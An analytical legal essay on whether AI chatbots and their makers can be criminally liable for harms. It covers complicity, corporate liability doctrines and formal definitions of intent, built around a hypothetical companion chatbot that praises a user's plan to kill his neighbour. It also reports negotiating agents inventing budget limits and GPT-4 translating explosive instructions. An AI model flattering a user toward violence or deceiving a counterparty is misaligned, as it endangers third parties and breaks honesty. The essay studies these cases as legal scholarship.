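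A charge based on the developers' own recklessness or negligence would fit these allegations better. The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) reports that legal experts told AFP those were the most plausible charges. Such charges are often misdemeanours, with lighter sentences. One of the experts, Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, thought a conviction would be difficult without internal documents showing that the company had recognized the risk and not taken it seriously enough. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) also interprets the subpoena as a search for evidence that OpenAI knew of a risk and went ahead anyway. The tester's report in the companion chatbot example is a document of this kind.

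Even with one, a conviction would be far from certain. Just Security describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto. Prosecutors argued that executives had known of the defect and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. But in *People v. Knoller*, a California jury convicted a woman of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents. The manager also had a warning, but it contained a count of endorsements of violence and no record of attacks. Unlike the dogs, the user also decided to commit murder.

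The Florida investigation was still under way on 8 September 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*). By then the state had also sued OpenAI, and Uthmeier had called for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid crimes. In a woman's separate civil suit over the shooting, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

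### "If it were a person"

Uthmeier's comparison works well for the first element of complicity. A person who answered a gunman's practical questions would have helped him. The amount of help is irrelevant, so it would be no defence that the gunman could have found the same facts in a library.

Whether the mental element is met depends on which person one imagines answering the questions. A librarian who suspects nothing is innocent, while a friend who knows about the plan and wants it to succeed is guilty of murder. A clerk on an enquiry line might realize what the caller intends and answer anyway, because the job is to answer everyone. The clerk would not be an accomplice under the *Model Penal Code*, though a court that followed the remark in *Lauria* about serious crimes might let a jury infer intent.

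Accounts differ on which of these people ChatGPT resembles. Sheppard writes that the gunman had made his intentions clear, which would rule out a comparison with the unsuspecting librarian. OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers to questions, which would make it more like the librarian or, at worst, the clerk. The chat logs may settle what a human reader would have understood from the questions, but they cannot show that ChatGPT wanted the attack to succeed, and Sheppard argues that software has no such desire. Anyone who imagines a person in ChatGPT's place, understanding the plan and choosing to help, is assuming the mental state that a prosecutor would have to prove.

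The comparison is stronger in the companion chatbot example, where the user said outright that he wanted to kill his neighbour. Suppose a lonely man's only friend calls every one of his ideas brave, including this one, because he enjoys their time together. The friend would rather nobody died, but he knows about the plan and encourages it anyway, and a jury might well infer that he intended to encourage a murder. The chatbot's replies resemble the friend's, but nobody at the company knew of the plan as the friend did.

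### Innocent agents

A person can be guilty of a crime that an innocent person carries out. Krook describes an old English case in which Saunders poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife. She ate some and gave the rest to their child, who died. The mother knew nothing about the poison and was not guilty. Saunders was guilty of murder, although he had not given the child the apple. The law treats someone in the mother's position as an instrument, called an innocent agent, and attributes the act to whoever set it in motion. Someone who is insane or too young to be criminally responsible can also be an innocent agent.

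The law does not recognize a guilty mind in a chatbot, so the innocent agent doctrine would apply to a man who deliberately built one to talk lonely people into murder. His intent and the chatbot's words would together make him guilty. But the doctrine attributes the act only to a person who already has the required mental state. Saunders was guilty because he meant to kill. If he had believed the apple he handed his wife was wholesome, no one would have been guilty of murder.

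In the companion chatbot example, the user cannot be the innocent agent, because he knew what he was doing. A prosecutor could argue that the chatbot was the innocent agent, and that the company should be held responsible for its praise as if an employee had written it. That would establish the act of encouragement, but the prosecutor would still need someone who intended the killing. If the user had been so deluded that he was legally insane, he might count as an innocent agent himself, but the result would be much the same because the manager would not have meant to use him to kill anyone.

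Krook reaches a similar result with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. A user tells it to make money, and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to run it. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the software cannot be prosecuted. The hired workers are guilty only if they knew what they were doing, so it is possible that nobody is guilty.

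Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal law scholar, set out three models for such cases in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). The first treats the AI as an innocent agent through which the programmer or user commits the offence. Hallevy accepted that this model does not work when neither of them planned the offence.

His second model covers programmers and users who did not plan the offence but should have foreseen it as a natural and probable consequence of their actions. If they were using the system to commit one crime and it committed another, Hallevy would hold them liable for both. If they intended no crime, they would be liable only for an offence that requires no more than negligence. The companion chatbot company intended no crime, so this model points to negligent homicide, where a state has that offence, rather than murder. A prosecutor would have to show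 that a killing was a probable result of releasing the new version without the fix, which the company's figures cannot establish. American law has also become less accepting of the idea behind this model. The *Model Penal Code* does not make accomplices liable for every natural and probable consequence of the crime they helped with, and California has abolished that rule for murder.

Hallevy's third model treats the AI system as the offender. He argued that software which takes in information and pursues a goal can satisfy the legal tests for knowledge and intent. Krook points out that the law currently regards AI as property, not as a person who can stand trial. Even if that changed, a prosecutor would have to explain how pursuing high ratings and long sessions, as the companion chatbot was trained to do, amounted to intending a man's death.

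## How a company can be guilty when no employee is

Nobody at the company in the companion chatbot example meant the neighbour to die, so the user is the only person a prosecutor could charge with intending the death. The company itself may still be a defendant. A company has no mind in the ordinary sense, so every legal system that punishes companies needs a rule for deciding what a company knew or intended. Some of these rules require at least one guilty employee, while others combine what several people did or knew, so that a company can be convicted even if each of its employees is innocent.

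### Respondeat superior

The doctrine of respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", makes an employer responsible for what an employee does at work. It began in civil law, and the U.S. Supreme Court extended it to crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railroad's traffic managers had broken a federal statute by refunding part of the published freight rate on sugar shipments. The railroad argued that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court answered that companies conducted most of the country's business, and that exempting them would remove the only effective way to stop such refunds.

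In a federal case, the prosecution must show that an employee of any rank committed a crime while doing his job and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. But homicide is usually a state crime, and the *Model Penal Code* requires prosecutors to prove more. For serious crimes, they must usually show that the board, or a manager senior enough to represent company policy, authorized, committed or recklessly tolerated the offence.

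The manager in the companion chatbot example released the new version as part of the job and to lengthen sessions, so the federal conditions about work and benefit are easy to meet. But the manager's conduct can make the company guilty only of crimes the manager committed. The manager did not commit incitement or complicity, so a prosecutor would have to rely on crimes of recklessness or negligence. The tester reported the danger and asked for the fix, and so committed no crime that could be attributed to the company.

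### Collective knowledge

The leading case on combining what employees know is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. Banks had to report any cash transaction above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports until it received a subpoena.

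The trial judge told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew through their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this instruction let the jury convict it merely for poor internal communications. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and cannot claim innocence on the ground that no single employee had all of it.

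The statute also required willfulness, which the jurors could find if an employee had willfully failed to file or if the failure resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". They convicted the bank on 31 counts and acquitted two former head tellers of aiding the offences.

The prosecution may not have needed to combine what different employees knew. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file because McDonough was "a good customer". The offence was also regulatory, and the First Circuit relied on earlier decisions that had defined willfulness under regulatory statutes as indifference to the law's requirements, which is very different from intending someone's death.

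Later courts have been wary of going further. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud case, a federal appeals court looked for the guilty state of mind in the individual officials responsible for a statement, not in the company's staff as a whole. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another appeals court threw out a civil fraud verdict because the jury could have inferred a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of innocent knowledge. Facts can be combined in a way that intentions cannot. If one employee knows a bridge's weight limit and another knows a lorry's weight, the company has the information to work out that the lorry is too heavy. But if neither employee wants the bridge to collapse, combining their intentions does not show that the company wants it to collapse.

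In the companion chatbot example, collective knowledge adds little to what the manager already knew from reading the tester's report. The user's threats were on the company's servers, but no employee had read them, and the rule in *Bank of New England* counts only what employees know. The result might change if someone in the complaints department had a file of attacks by earlier users. Together with the tester's report, that file could show that the company knew people were acting on the chatbot's endorsements, though it would not show that anyone wanted them to.

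### Willful blindness

Someone who suspects the truth may avoid confirming it so that he can later deny knowing it. American courts can treat this willful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a Hong Kong manufacturer copied a French competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that a defendant is willfully blind only if he believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Someone who merely knows of a substantial risk is only reckless.

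Gervais and Nay apply this doctrine to AI companies. They argue that if a company can test how an opaque system behaves under stress and deliberately doesn't, a court may infer that the company knew what it avoided learning.

The companion chatbot company never checked whether the chatbot's endorsements led to attacks. If nobody thought to ask, or the work seemed too expensive, the company only failed to investigate. If the manager told the tester to stop following up because the answer might be awkward in court, a jury could call that a deliberate step to avoid knowing. The prosecutor would also need evidence that the manager thought attacks were highly probable. Even then, the prosecutor would have proved only knowledge that some users attack people, and the *Model Penal Code* requires an accomplice to act with purpose.

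### Senior managers in the United Kingdom

English prosecutors long faced a harder task than American ones. Under the identification doctrine, a company had a guilty mind only if the person who was its "directing mind and will" had one. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1972), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price because the shop's manager had not checked the shelves. The House of Lords held that the manager of one shop among hundreds was not Tesco's directing mind, and Tesco was cleared.

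In practice, a company could be guilty only through the guilt of a board member, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains. This doctrine favoured large companies, whose directors are furthest from the daily work. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. A manslaughter prosecution of the operator collapsed because prosecutors could not show that anyone senior enough was personally guilty, and the court would not add together the faults of several people.

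Parliament relaxed the rule in 2023 for economic crimes such as fraud and bribery. A company commits such a crime if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extended the 2023 change to every criminal offence. The section came into force on 29 June 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026).

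A senior manager is someone with a significant role in making decisions about, or running, the whole or a substantial part of a company's activities. Another law firm's guide, CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, says the facts of each case are likely to matter more than job titles. In its example, a hospital could now be criminally liable if a senior doctor uses the role to facilitate wrongdoing against a patient. British prosecutors, unlike American ones, do not have to show that the manager meant to benefit the company. Good preventive procedures are no defence either. But Slaughter and May reported in May 2026 that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version of the law.

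If the companion chatbot company were British, the manager in charge of its next version could well count as a senior manager. The reform increases the number of people whose crimes count as the company's, but one of them must still commit a crime. The manager did not believe that a killing would happen, and so did not commit the offence of encouraging a crime under the Serious Crime Act 2007. The company is therefore not liable for that offence under section 250.

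A British prosecutor could avoid this problem by using the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, which does not require any individual to be guilty. A company is guilty under the Act if the way it manages its activities causes a death through a gross breach of a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to act reasonably, that it owed to the victim. Senior management's failings must be a substantial part of the breach. The prosecutor would have to establish that a chatbot company owes this duty to a neighbour who has never used its product.

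### Corporate culture in Australia and combined fault in Canada

Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 lets prosecutors prove a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness through its corporate culture, which includes its attitudes, policies and usual practices. They can show that the culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required obedience to the law. For crimes of negligence, a court can add together the conduct of any number of employees, even if none was negligent alone. The company's failure to get relevant information to the people who needed it can be evidence of that negligence. The Bank of New England had complained that it might be convicted for this sort of failure.

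If the companion chatbot company put session length ahead of safety reports in release after release, that would be good evidence of its culture, and much better evidence than a single decision by one manager. An employee, agent or officer must also carry out the physical part of the offence, and a court would have to stretch those words to include a chatbot. The Code applies only to federal offences, however, and murder and manslaughter are mostly state matters in Australia.

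Canada changed its law after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners in 1992 and the prosecution of two managers collapsed. Since 2004, prosecutors of negligence offences have been able to combine the conduct of several employees or contractors as if one person had done it all. They must also prove that the responsible senior officer, or the senior officers together, fell markedly below the standard of care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence. For crimes of intent or knowledge, Canadian law still requires a senior officer with a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors can meet this requirement, for example, by showing that the officer knew an employee was committing or about to commit the offence and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it.

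Canada's negligence rule suits the companion chatbot example unusually well. The engineers chose ratings and session length as the objective without having seen the chatbot endorse violence. The manager saw the tester's report but had not built the system. Their combined conduct amounts to training a chatbot to please its users and releasing it with a known tendency to endorse violence. A prosecutor could charge the company with criminal negligence causing death, which requires wanton or reckless disregard for other people's lives or safety. The tester's conduct would count in the company's favour if anyone had acted on the report, but the manager's decision makes the report evidence against the company.

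### The decision to release a product

Gervais and Nay recommend that prosecutors focus on the decision to deploy an AI system. A person can be reckless without foreseeing exactly how the harm will happen, so a prosecutor need not show that anyone predicted this conversation or this killing. The manager knew about the endorsements, and longer sessions are a poor reason for accepting a danger to life. The defence would dispute whether the danger was substantial, and the company has no data to settle the question.

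A reckless endangerment charge would avoid some of the difficulties of a homicide charge. The *Model Penal Code* makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the prosecution would not have to prove that the chatbot's praise led to the killing.

Indiana's prosecution of Ford shows how hard it can be to convict a company of homicide for a dangerous product. In August 1978, a van struck a Ford Pinto from behind, causing a fatal fire. The relevant law was newer than the car, so prosecutors had to argue that Ford had been reckless in the 41 days before the crash by not repairing the car or warning its owners. The judge excluded many of Ford's internal documents because they concerned earlier models. Ford argued that the impact would have ruptured the fuel tank of any comparable car, and the jury acquitted it in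 March 1980.

In November 2018, a worn hook broke on a nearly century-old transmission tower owned by the California utility PG&E. The live line it had held started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Prosecutors accused PG&E of neglecting inspection and maintenance for years, but they charged no employees. In June 2020 the company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter, which in California can be based on criminal negligence.

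PG&E pleaded guilty while trying to leave bankruptcy, so unlike in Ford's trial, no jury tested the evidence. Causation was also simpler, because the company's own equipment started the fire. In the Pinto case another driver's van caused the crash, and in the companion chatbot example the user chose to kill. But the tester's report is a clear warning, written before the death, about the version the company later released, which is better evidence than Ford's jury saw.

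The fines at stake were small for companies of that size. Ford risked at most $30,000, and PG&E was fined about $3.5 million, well below the $6 million a year the chatbot fix would cost. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note a continuing debate over whether fines can adequately punish or deter a defendant that cannot go to prison. Slaughter and May point out that a conviction can also bring shareholder lawsuits, closer regulation and exclusion from public contracts, which may cost more than the fine.

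### Algorithms as part of the company

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, thinks companies will escape more and more liability as software replaces employees. Respondeat superior depends on an employee's mental state, but an algorithm is not an employee and has no mental state to attribute to the company. In a summary of his argument on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he warns that companies may automate before anyone has properly tested the software, because misconduct by an algorithm carries less legal risk than misconduct by employees.

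In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, Diamantis starts from the philosophical thesis that a person's mind includes anything that sufficiently assists their thinking, even a rolodex or a calculator. He concludes that a company's mind can include its algorithms. Under his test, if a company uses algorithms to do employees' work, the law should treat it as having the same mental state as an imaginary company whose employees behaved in the same pattern.

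In the companion chatbot example, Diamantis's test would compare the company with a firm that pays people to chat with lonely customers. An employee who had spent weeks calling this user's plan brave would have known about the plan and the victim. The chatbot company could therefore count as having known about them too, even though no employee read the conversation. That would remove one of the largest gaps in the prosecution's case.

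Purpose is harder to infer from the pattern. In most conversations about hurting someone, the chatbot did not endorse the idea. That is more like the behavior of employees who were too eager to please than of employees who wanted people dead. A jury could therefore find that the company knew about the plan and still doubt that it wanted the killing.

Diamantis (2021) also proposes, in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, that an injury caused by an algorithm should count as the act of a company that has substantial control over the algorithm and seeks substantial benefit from it. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, would treat an algorithm that meets a similar test as an employee when it causes harm, so that existing rules about employees apply. The companion chatbot's company meets both conditions, since it trains the chatbot, can add the fix and profits from long sessions.

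"Substantial" is a vague basis for a conviction. Diamantis accepts that a fixed threshold would be more predictable, but he thinks companies would evade it by dividing control and profits among themselves. He also rejects making companies strictly liable for everything their algorithms do, partly because this could discourage innovation. Courts would still have to decide which company an algorithm belongs to when one firm develops it, another licenses it and a third modifies it.

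Brady makes a different objection in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, which is that software does not intend to benefit its employer as a person might. She argues that it carries out a design the company chose, so treating it like a rogue employee makes its behaviour look more independent than it is. She would treat AI as an extension of the company, which is closer to Diamantis's idea of an extended mind. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) builds on that idea and proposes measurements and audit records to help courts establish what a company knows when it relies on AI to store and retrieve information.

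Calling the chatbot an employee would also leave intent, the hardest part of a murder case, unresolved. Unlike a human employee, the chatbot provides only words, without a mental state, and a court would still have to decide what intent to attach to them. Gervais and Nay fear that stretching mens rea too far could damage the credibility of criminal law, and they would keep prosecution as a backstop to civil liability and regulation. Mukherjee and Chang propose a more modest approach, which treats the system's safety features as evidence of how careful the people responsible for it had been. The missing fix would then count against the manager and the company, and nobody would have to decide whether a chatbot can intend anything.

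### Internal documents and the incentive not to test

Under most of these rules, the companion chatbot case would depend on the company's own records. The tester's report proves what the manager knew and how cheaply the company could have reduced the danger. An email explaining that the fix would shorten sessions would prove why the manager rejected it. Records of earlier attacks could establish knowledge rather than just recklessness, and an instruction not to collect such records would support a finding of willful blindness. Release policies could show the company's culture, and organization charts could show whether the manager was senior enough to represent it.

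According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, the state's subpoena to OpenAI also covers policies on reporting possible crimes to the police and the dates of any policy changes. A company's conduct after the harm can matter too. In *Bank of New England*, the jurors could treat the bank's slow response to the investigation as evidence of its earlier attitude.

AI companies could complain, with some force, that such cases punish them for testing. If the tester had never looked at past conversations, the manager could truthfully deny knowing about the endorsements, and a charge of recklessness would probably fail. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to test less or write less down. But the report harms the company mainly because the manager read it and released the chatbot without the fix. Had the manager added the fix, the same report would be evidence of care. Britain's 2026 reform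 gives companies too little credit for such care, because good procedures are no defence under it. They are a defence to the separate British offences of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion and fraud.

Willful blindness partly answers the complaint, because a company that avoids a test for fear of the result may be treated as if it knew the result. But *Global-Tech* limits this to defendants who believe the fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it, so a company that never thinks about the danger is not willfully blind. Gervais and Nay expect such ignorance to become less believable as evidence about AI systems accumulates. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, for example, training on user approval produced a chatbot that encouraged violence. But a manager who has read about these experiments knows only that chatbots can behave this way, and may still not know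 whether the company's own chatbot does.

Liability for criminal negligence gives companies a stronger reason to test their chatbots. Under Canada's combined-fault rule, Australia's negligence provision or Britain's corporate manslaughter law, a court can treat a company's failure to look for an obvious danger as part of its fault. A court could then convict the chatbot company without the tester's report if the prosecution proved that any competent company would have checked how its chatbot responded to threats.

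## Assigning intent to the system or its objective

Prosecutors can charge criminal negligence without showing what anyone at the company wanted, but incitement, solicitation and complicity depend on intent. No employee in the companion chatbot example wanted the neighbour dead. Several scholars have therefore looked for intent in the software, or proposed that the law assign it. Ashton and Franklin argue that this might be necessary. Some acts, such as deception, are wrong because of the intent behind them, so a court that refuses to find intent in an algorithm cannot enforce the laws against such acts when an algorithm commits them.

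### Presumed intent and reasonable care

Ayres and Balkin borrow two methods that courts use when they cannot tell what someone was thinking, or when a defendant such as a company has no single mind. One is ascribed intent, which courts assign based on outward conduct, whatever the actor's mental state. The other is an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

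Under this proposal, courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a law requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness of a human actor, the people who design, maintain and use the program would instead have to take reasonable care. If a program replaced someone whom the law holds to a higher standard, such as a financial adviser who must put clients first, the company running it would have to meet that standard too. Otherwise companies could reduce their legal duties by replacing people with software.

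In the companion chatbot example, the presumption would establish intent because the user kept saying that he wanted to kill his neighbour, which made a killing a foreseeable result of praising the plan. The presumption is much broader than the American civil rule on substantially certain results, which Ayres and Balkin cite as a precedent. It is closer to the abolished English presumption about natural and probable consequences.

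Ayres and Balkin think a rule too harsh for people can be fair for software. The concern in *Counterman* about discouraging lawful speech does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They argue that listeners' own free-speech rights do not normally change the standard. For example, someone who knowingly defames a public figure is liable even if the audience wanted to hear the statement.

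This argument is persuasive about software, but less so about the companies that would pay damages. If the law presumed that a firm intended every foreseeable result, the firm might stop its chatbot from discussing anger at all, and some users would lose a conversation that could have calmed them. The reasonable-care standard reduces that risk because a firm that takes sensible precautions is less likely to be held liable.

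### Intent as a legal tool

Gervais and Nay argue that the law uses intent as a tool for deciding which agreements count, who deserves blame and when a risk calls for stricter duties. They say the law has never treated intent as simply what is in someone's mind. In the contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm claimed that he had been joking. The court rejected this defence and judged him by what his words and conduct reasonably conveyed. A court could therefore treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for one legal purpose and not for another.

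Under one proposal, courts would consider five factors: how far the system acts on its own initiative, whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting is. The companion chatbot's design invites reliance, and its setting is risky because lonely people may come to it for company and advice. It showed little initiative, since the plan to kill was the user's own. It is also doubtful that the chatbot persisted in pursuing a goal, because it discouraged violence or changed the subject in 70% of the conversations about hurting someone.

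Some of these factors have little to do with purpose. Persistence is evidence that behaviour is aimed at something, but opacity is only a reason not to demand proof that a claimant cannot get. A list like this is better suited to a civil court deciding who should bear a loss than to a jury deciding whether someone is a murderer. Gervais and Nay themselves reject attributing criminal intent to the machine.

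They also ran two experiments to see whether AI agents behave in ways that courts treat as signs of intent in people. In one, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the test environment withheld software, blocked access to files and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched goals, and it almost never just repeated a failed command. It succeeded more often in the harshest trials than in the mildest, apparently because in the harshest ones it dropped its whole approach and tried another, for example by changing programming language.

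In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to keep costs down and obtain the source code, and the other to maximize revenue and protect intellectual property. They reached agreement every time, usually in under half the permitted rounds, but they invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. This result is more relevant to the companion chatbot because it shows software pursuing a goal by dishonest means that nobody had specified.

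But both experiments gave the agents an explicit goal, whereas the companion chatbot had no instruction to lengthen sessions and produced the kind of reply that training had favoured. Gervais and Nay give few other figures. Claude Code, an AI programming tool, built the experiments, ran them and made the first evaluation of the results, all with little human guidance.

Gervais and Nay also discuss a chatbot much like the companion. They argue that if its makers program it to maximize session time and it does so by exploiting emotional vulnerability, the resulting harm is "the successful execution of the design goal". That fairly describes the long session, but less clearly the killing.

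### What the chatbot intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intent in a way that can separate intended outcomes from those that are only foreseen. An agent intends an outcome of its action if a different action would be just as good for the agent, were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if something else were going to destroy it.

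In symbols, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and $\hat\pi$ an alternative policy. $U$ is the agent's score, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over chance events, and $Y$ a set of outcomes. In simplified form, the agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if, for some alternative $\hat\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y \leftarrow Y_\pi}\big]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The right-hand side is the alternative's average score when the outcomes in $Y$ are fixed as they would have been under $\pi$. Requiring the smallest set keeps out side effects that merely accompany the real reason. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, so that luck does not count as intent.

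Ward and colleagues apply a test of intent to a recommendation algorithm that shows addictive videos to maximize viewing time. The algorithm intends the user to watch, because if he were certain to watch anyway, any other video would serve its objective equally well. If he falls asleep with the app running, the algorithm does not intend the extra viewing time, because its choice of video did not affect it.

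Suppose that the companion chatbot's score is the length of a session, and that a session lasts 60 minutes if the chatbot endorses the user's plan and 40 if it discourages him, because endorsement makes him feel supported.

| Outcome guaranteed, whatever the reply | Score for endorsing | Score for discouraging | Does the chatbot intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | |
| A 60-minute session | 60 | 60 | Yes |
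| The user feels supported | 60 | 60 | Yes, as a means to a longer session |
| The neighbour's death | 60 | 40 | No |

The endorsement is an action rather than an outcome, and *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a separate test for actions. An agent intends an action if it had a choice and no alternative had a higher expected score. On these definitions, the chatbot intends the endorsement and the longer session, but not the killing.

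Changing the numbers would not help a prosecutor show intent. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its score. A death that doesn't affect session length is not on such a path. If the killing did affect the score, it would probably lower it, because an imprisoned user would stop using the system.

The result depends on how someone draws the causal diagram. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a runaway trolley heading for five people. Someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops. If the diagram shows the collision and the man's death as separate events, the person who diverted the trolley intended the collision but not the death. If it shows them as one event, that person intended the death. A prosecutor's expert could similarly treat making the user feel supported and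 making him feel supported in a murder plan as one outcome, and conclude that the chatbot intended to support the plan. That might satisfy a rule that requires only intended encouragement, but not one that requires the killing to be the aim.

A trained system may also pursue something other than its training objective. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that the agent did not intend to get the coin. Under the behavioural version of their definition, a system intends an outcome if it would act differently were that outcome guaranteed.

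An engineer could try this on the companion chatbot by replaying the conversation with a note that the user will stay for an hour whatever the reply. If the chatbot still called the plan brave, the longer session was not a sufficient reason for the endorsement, even though training had rewarded it. But such tests can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have made the model recognize what the instructions were for.

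### Side effects and oblique intent

The company's lawyers could argue that the killing was at most a side effect, and that a side effect is not an aim. But the law does not always excuse side effects. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, discusses a plane owner who blows up his own plane in flight to collect the insurance. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he did not intend to kill the passengers, yet an English jury could still convict him of murder. Ashton therefore adds a definition of oblique intent. In simplified notation, an agent obliquely intends a side effect $s$ if

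$$P(s \mid a) > C \quad\text{or}\quad P(s \mid a, g) > C$$

where $a$ is the action, $g$ is the goal the agent intends to achieve, and $C$ is a threshold that would be close to 1 if the law required virtual certainty.

The condition on the right covers plans that will probably fail. If the owner's bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding, the passengers will probably live, but they are certain to die if his plan succeeds. Ashton thinks the definition might be easier to apply because neither condition refers to the agent's score. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) adds that oblique intent often carries the same culpability as direct intent, so courts may not need to identify an algorithm's aim.

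On the available evidence, the killing in the companion chatbot example meets neither condition. The company has no figures showing that an endorsement is practically certain to lead to a death. The chatbot's success also doesn't depend on a death, because a session can last an hour without anyone dying.

### Using the system's behaviour as evidence

Two proposals from 2026 avoid claiming that software literally intends anything. In one, Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" framework, a court would treat a system's goal-directedness as a stand-in for intent, its capacity for prediction as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. The court would then map how the developer, any firm that adjusted the model, the company that deployed it and the user each influenced the result, and divide the fault among them.

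In the companion chatbot example, the map would lead a court to the manager as well as the user, and help it trace carelessness through a complicated chain of people and software. But the chatbot's goal-directedness is toward longer sessions, so using it as a stand-in for human intent would still leave the court without evidence that anyone at the company wanted a death.

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose measuring a system's "functional intentionality", or how far it behaves like an intentional actor. Evaluators would score the system from 0 to 4 on each of five traits: purpose, foresight, volition (acting without being prompted), commitment over time and coherence. The average would place it in one of five levels. They estimate that an imagined assistant that drafts and revises contracts with limited oversight would score about 3.0, in the second-highest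 level. Designers could lower a system's score by restricting its memory or planning, and systems with higher scores would need closer supervision.

Chiappetta and Mahari present the test as an unvalidated proposal. It may also miss a danger like the companion chatbot. Suppose evaluators gave the chatbot 3 for purpose, 1 each for foresight and volition, and 2 each for commitment and coherence. Its average of 1.8 would put it in the second-lowest level, where Chiappetta and Mahari consider standard monitoring sufficient. But a chatbot can call a murder plan brave without doing any planning itself. The score is therefore a better guide to how independently a system acts than to how much harm it can do.

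### Strict liability under another name

Assigning intent by rule may amount to strict liability. Suppose the company had installed the fix, and the user had received one of the 60 endorsements that still got through. A killing would have been just as foreseeable from the conversation, so Ayres and Balkin's presumption would still assign intent to the chatbot. If the law then attributed that intent to the company, the company's precautions would not affect its liability, and it would also carry the stigma of an intentional wrong.

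The reasonable-care standard avoids this result, because the company could point to the fix in its defence. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 Senate bill on AI in finance that takes a similar approach. The bill would remove the need to prove a guilty state of mind for securities violations, but would excuse anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

This is a good answer to the charge of strict liability, but it makes the assigned intent redundant. If the company is liable only when it failed to take reasonable care, a court can decide the case without asking what the chatbot intended.

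### Blaming and punishing machines

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) begins with an art project called Random Darknet Shopper, a program that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

Abbott and Sarch take seriously the objection that punishing a program is as confused as hitting a computer when it crashes, but they do not find it decisive. The law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own. Abbott and Sarch think the case for punishing AI is strongest for what they call a Hard AI Crime, in which software does something criminal and no identifiable person acted with criminal fault. Punishment might mean censuring, reprogramming or deactivating the system. It could have some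 deterrent effect and express society's condemnation.

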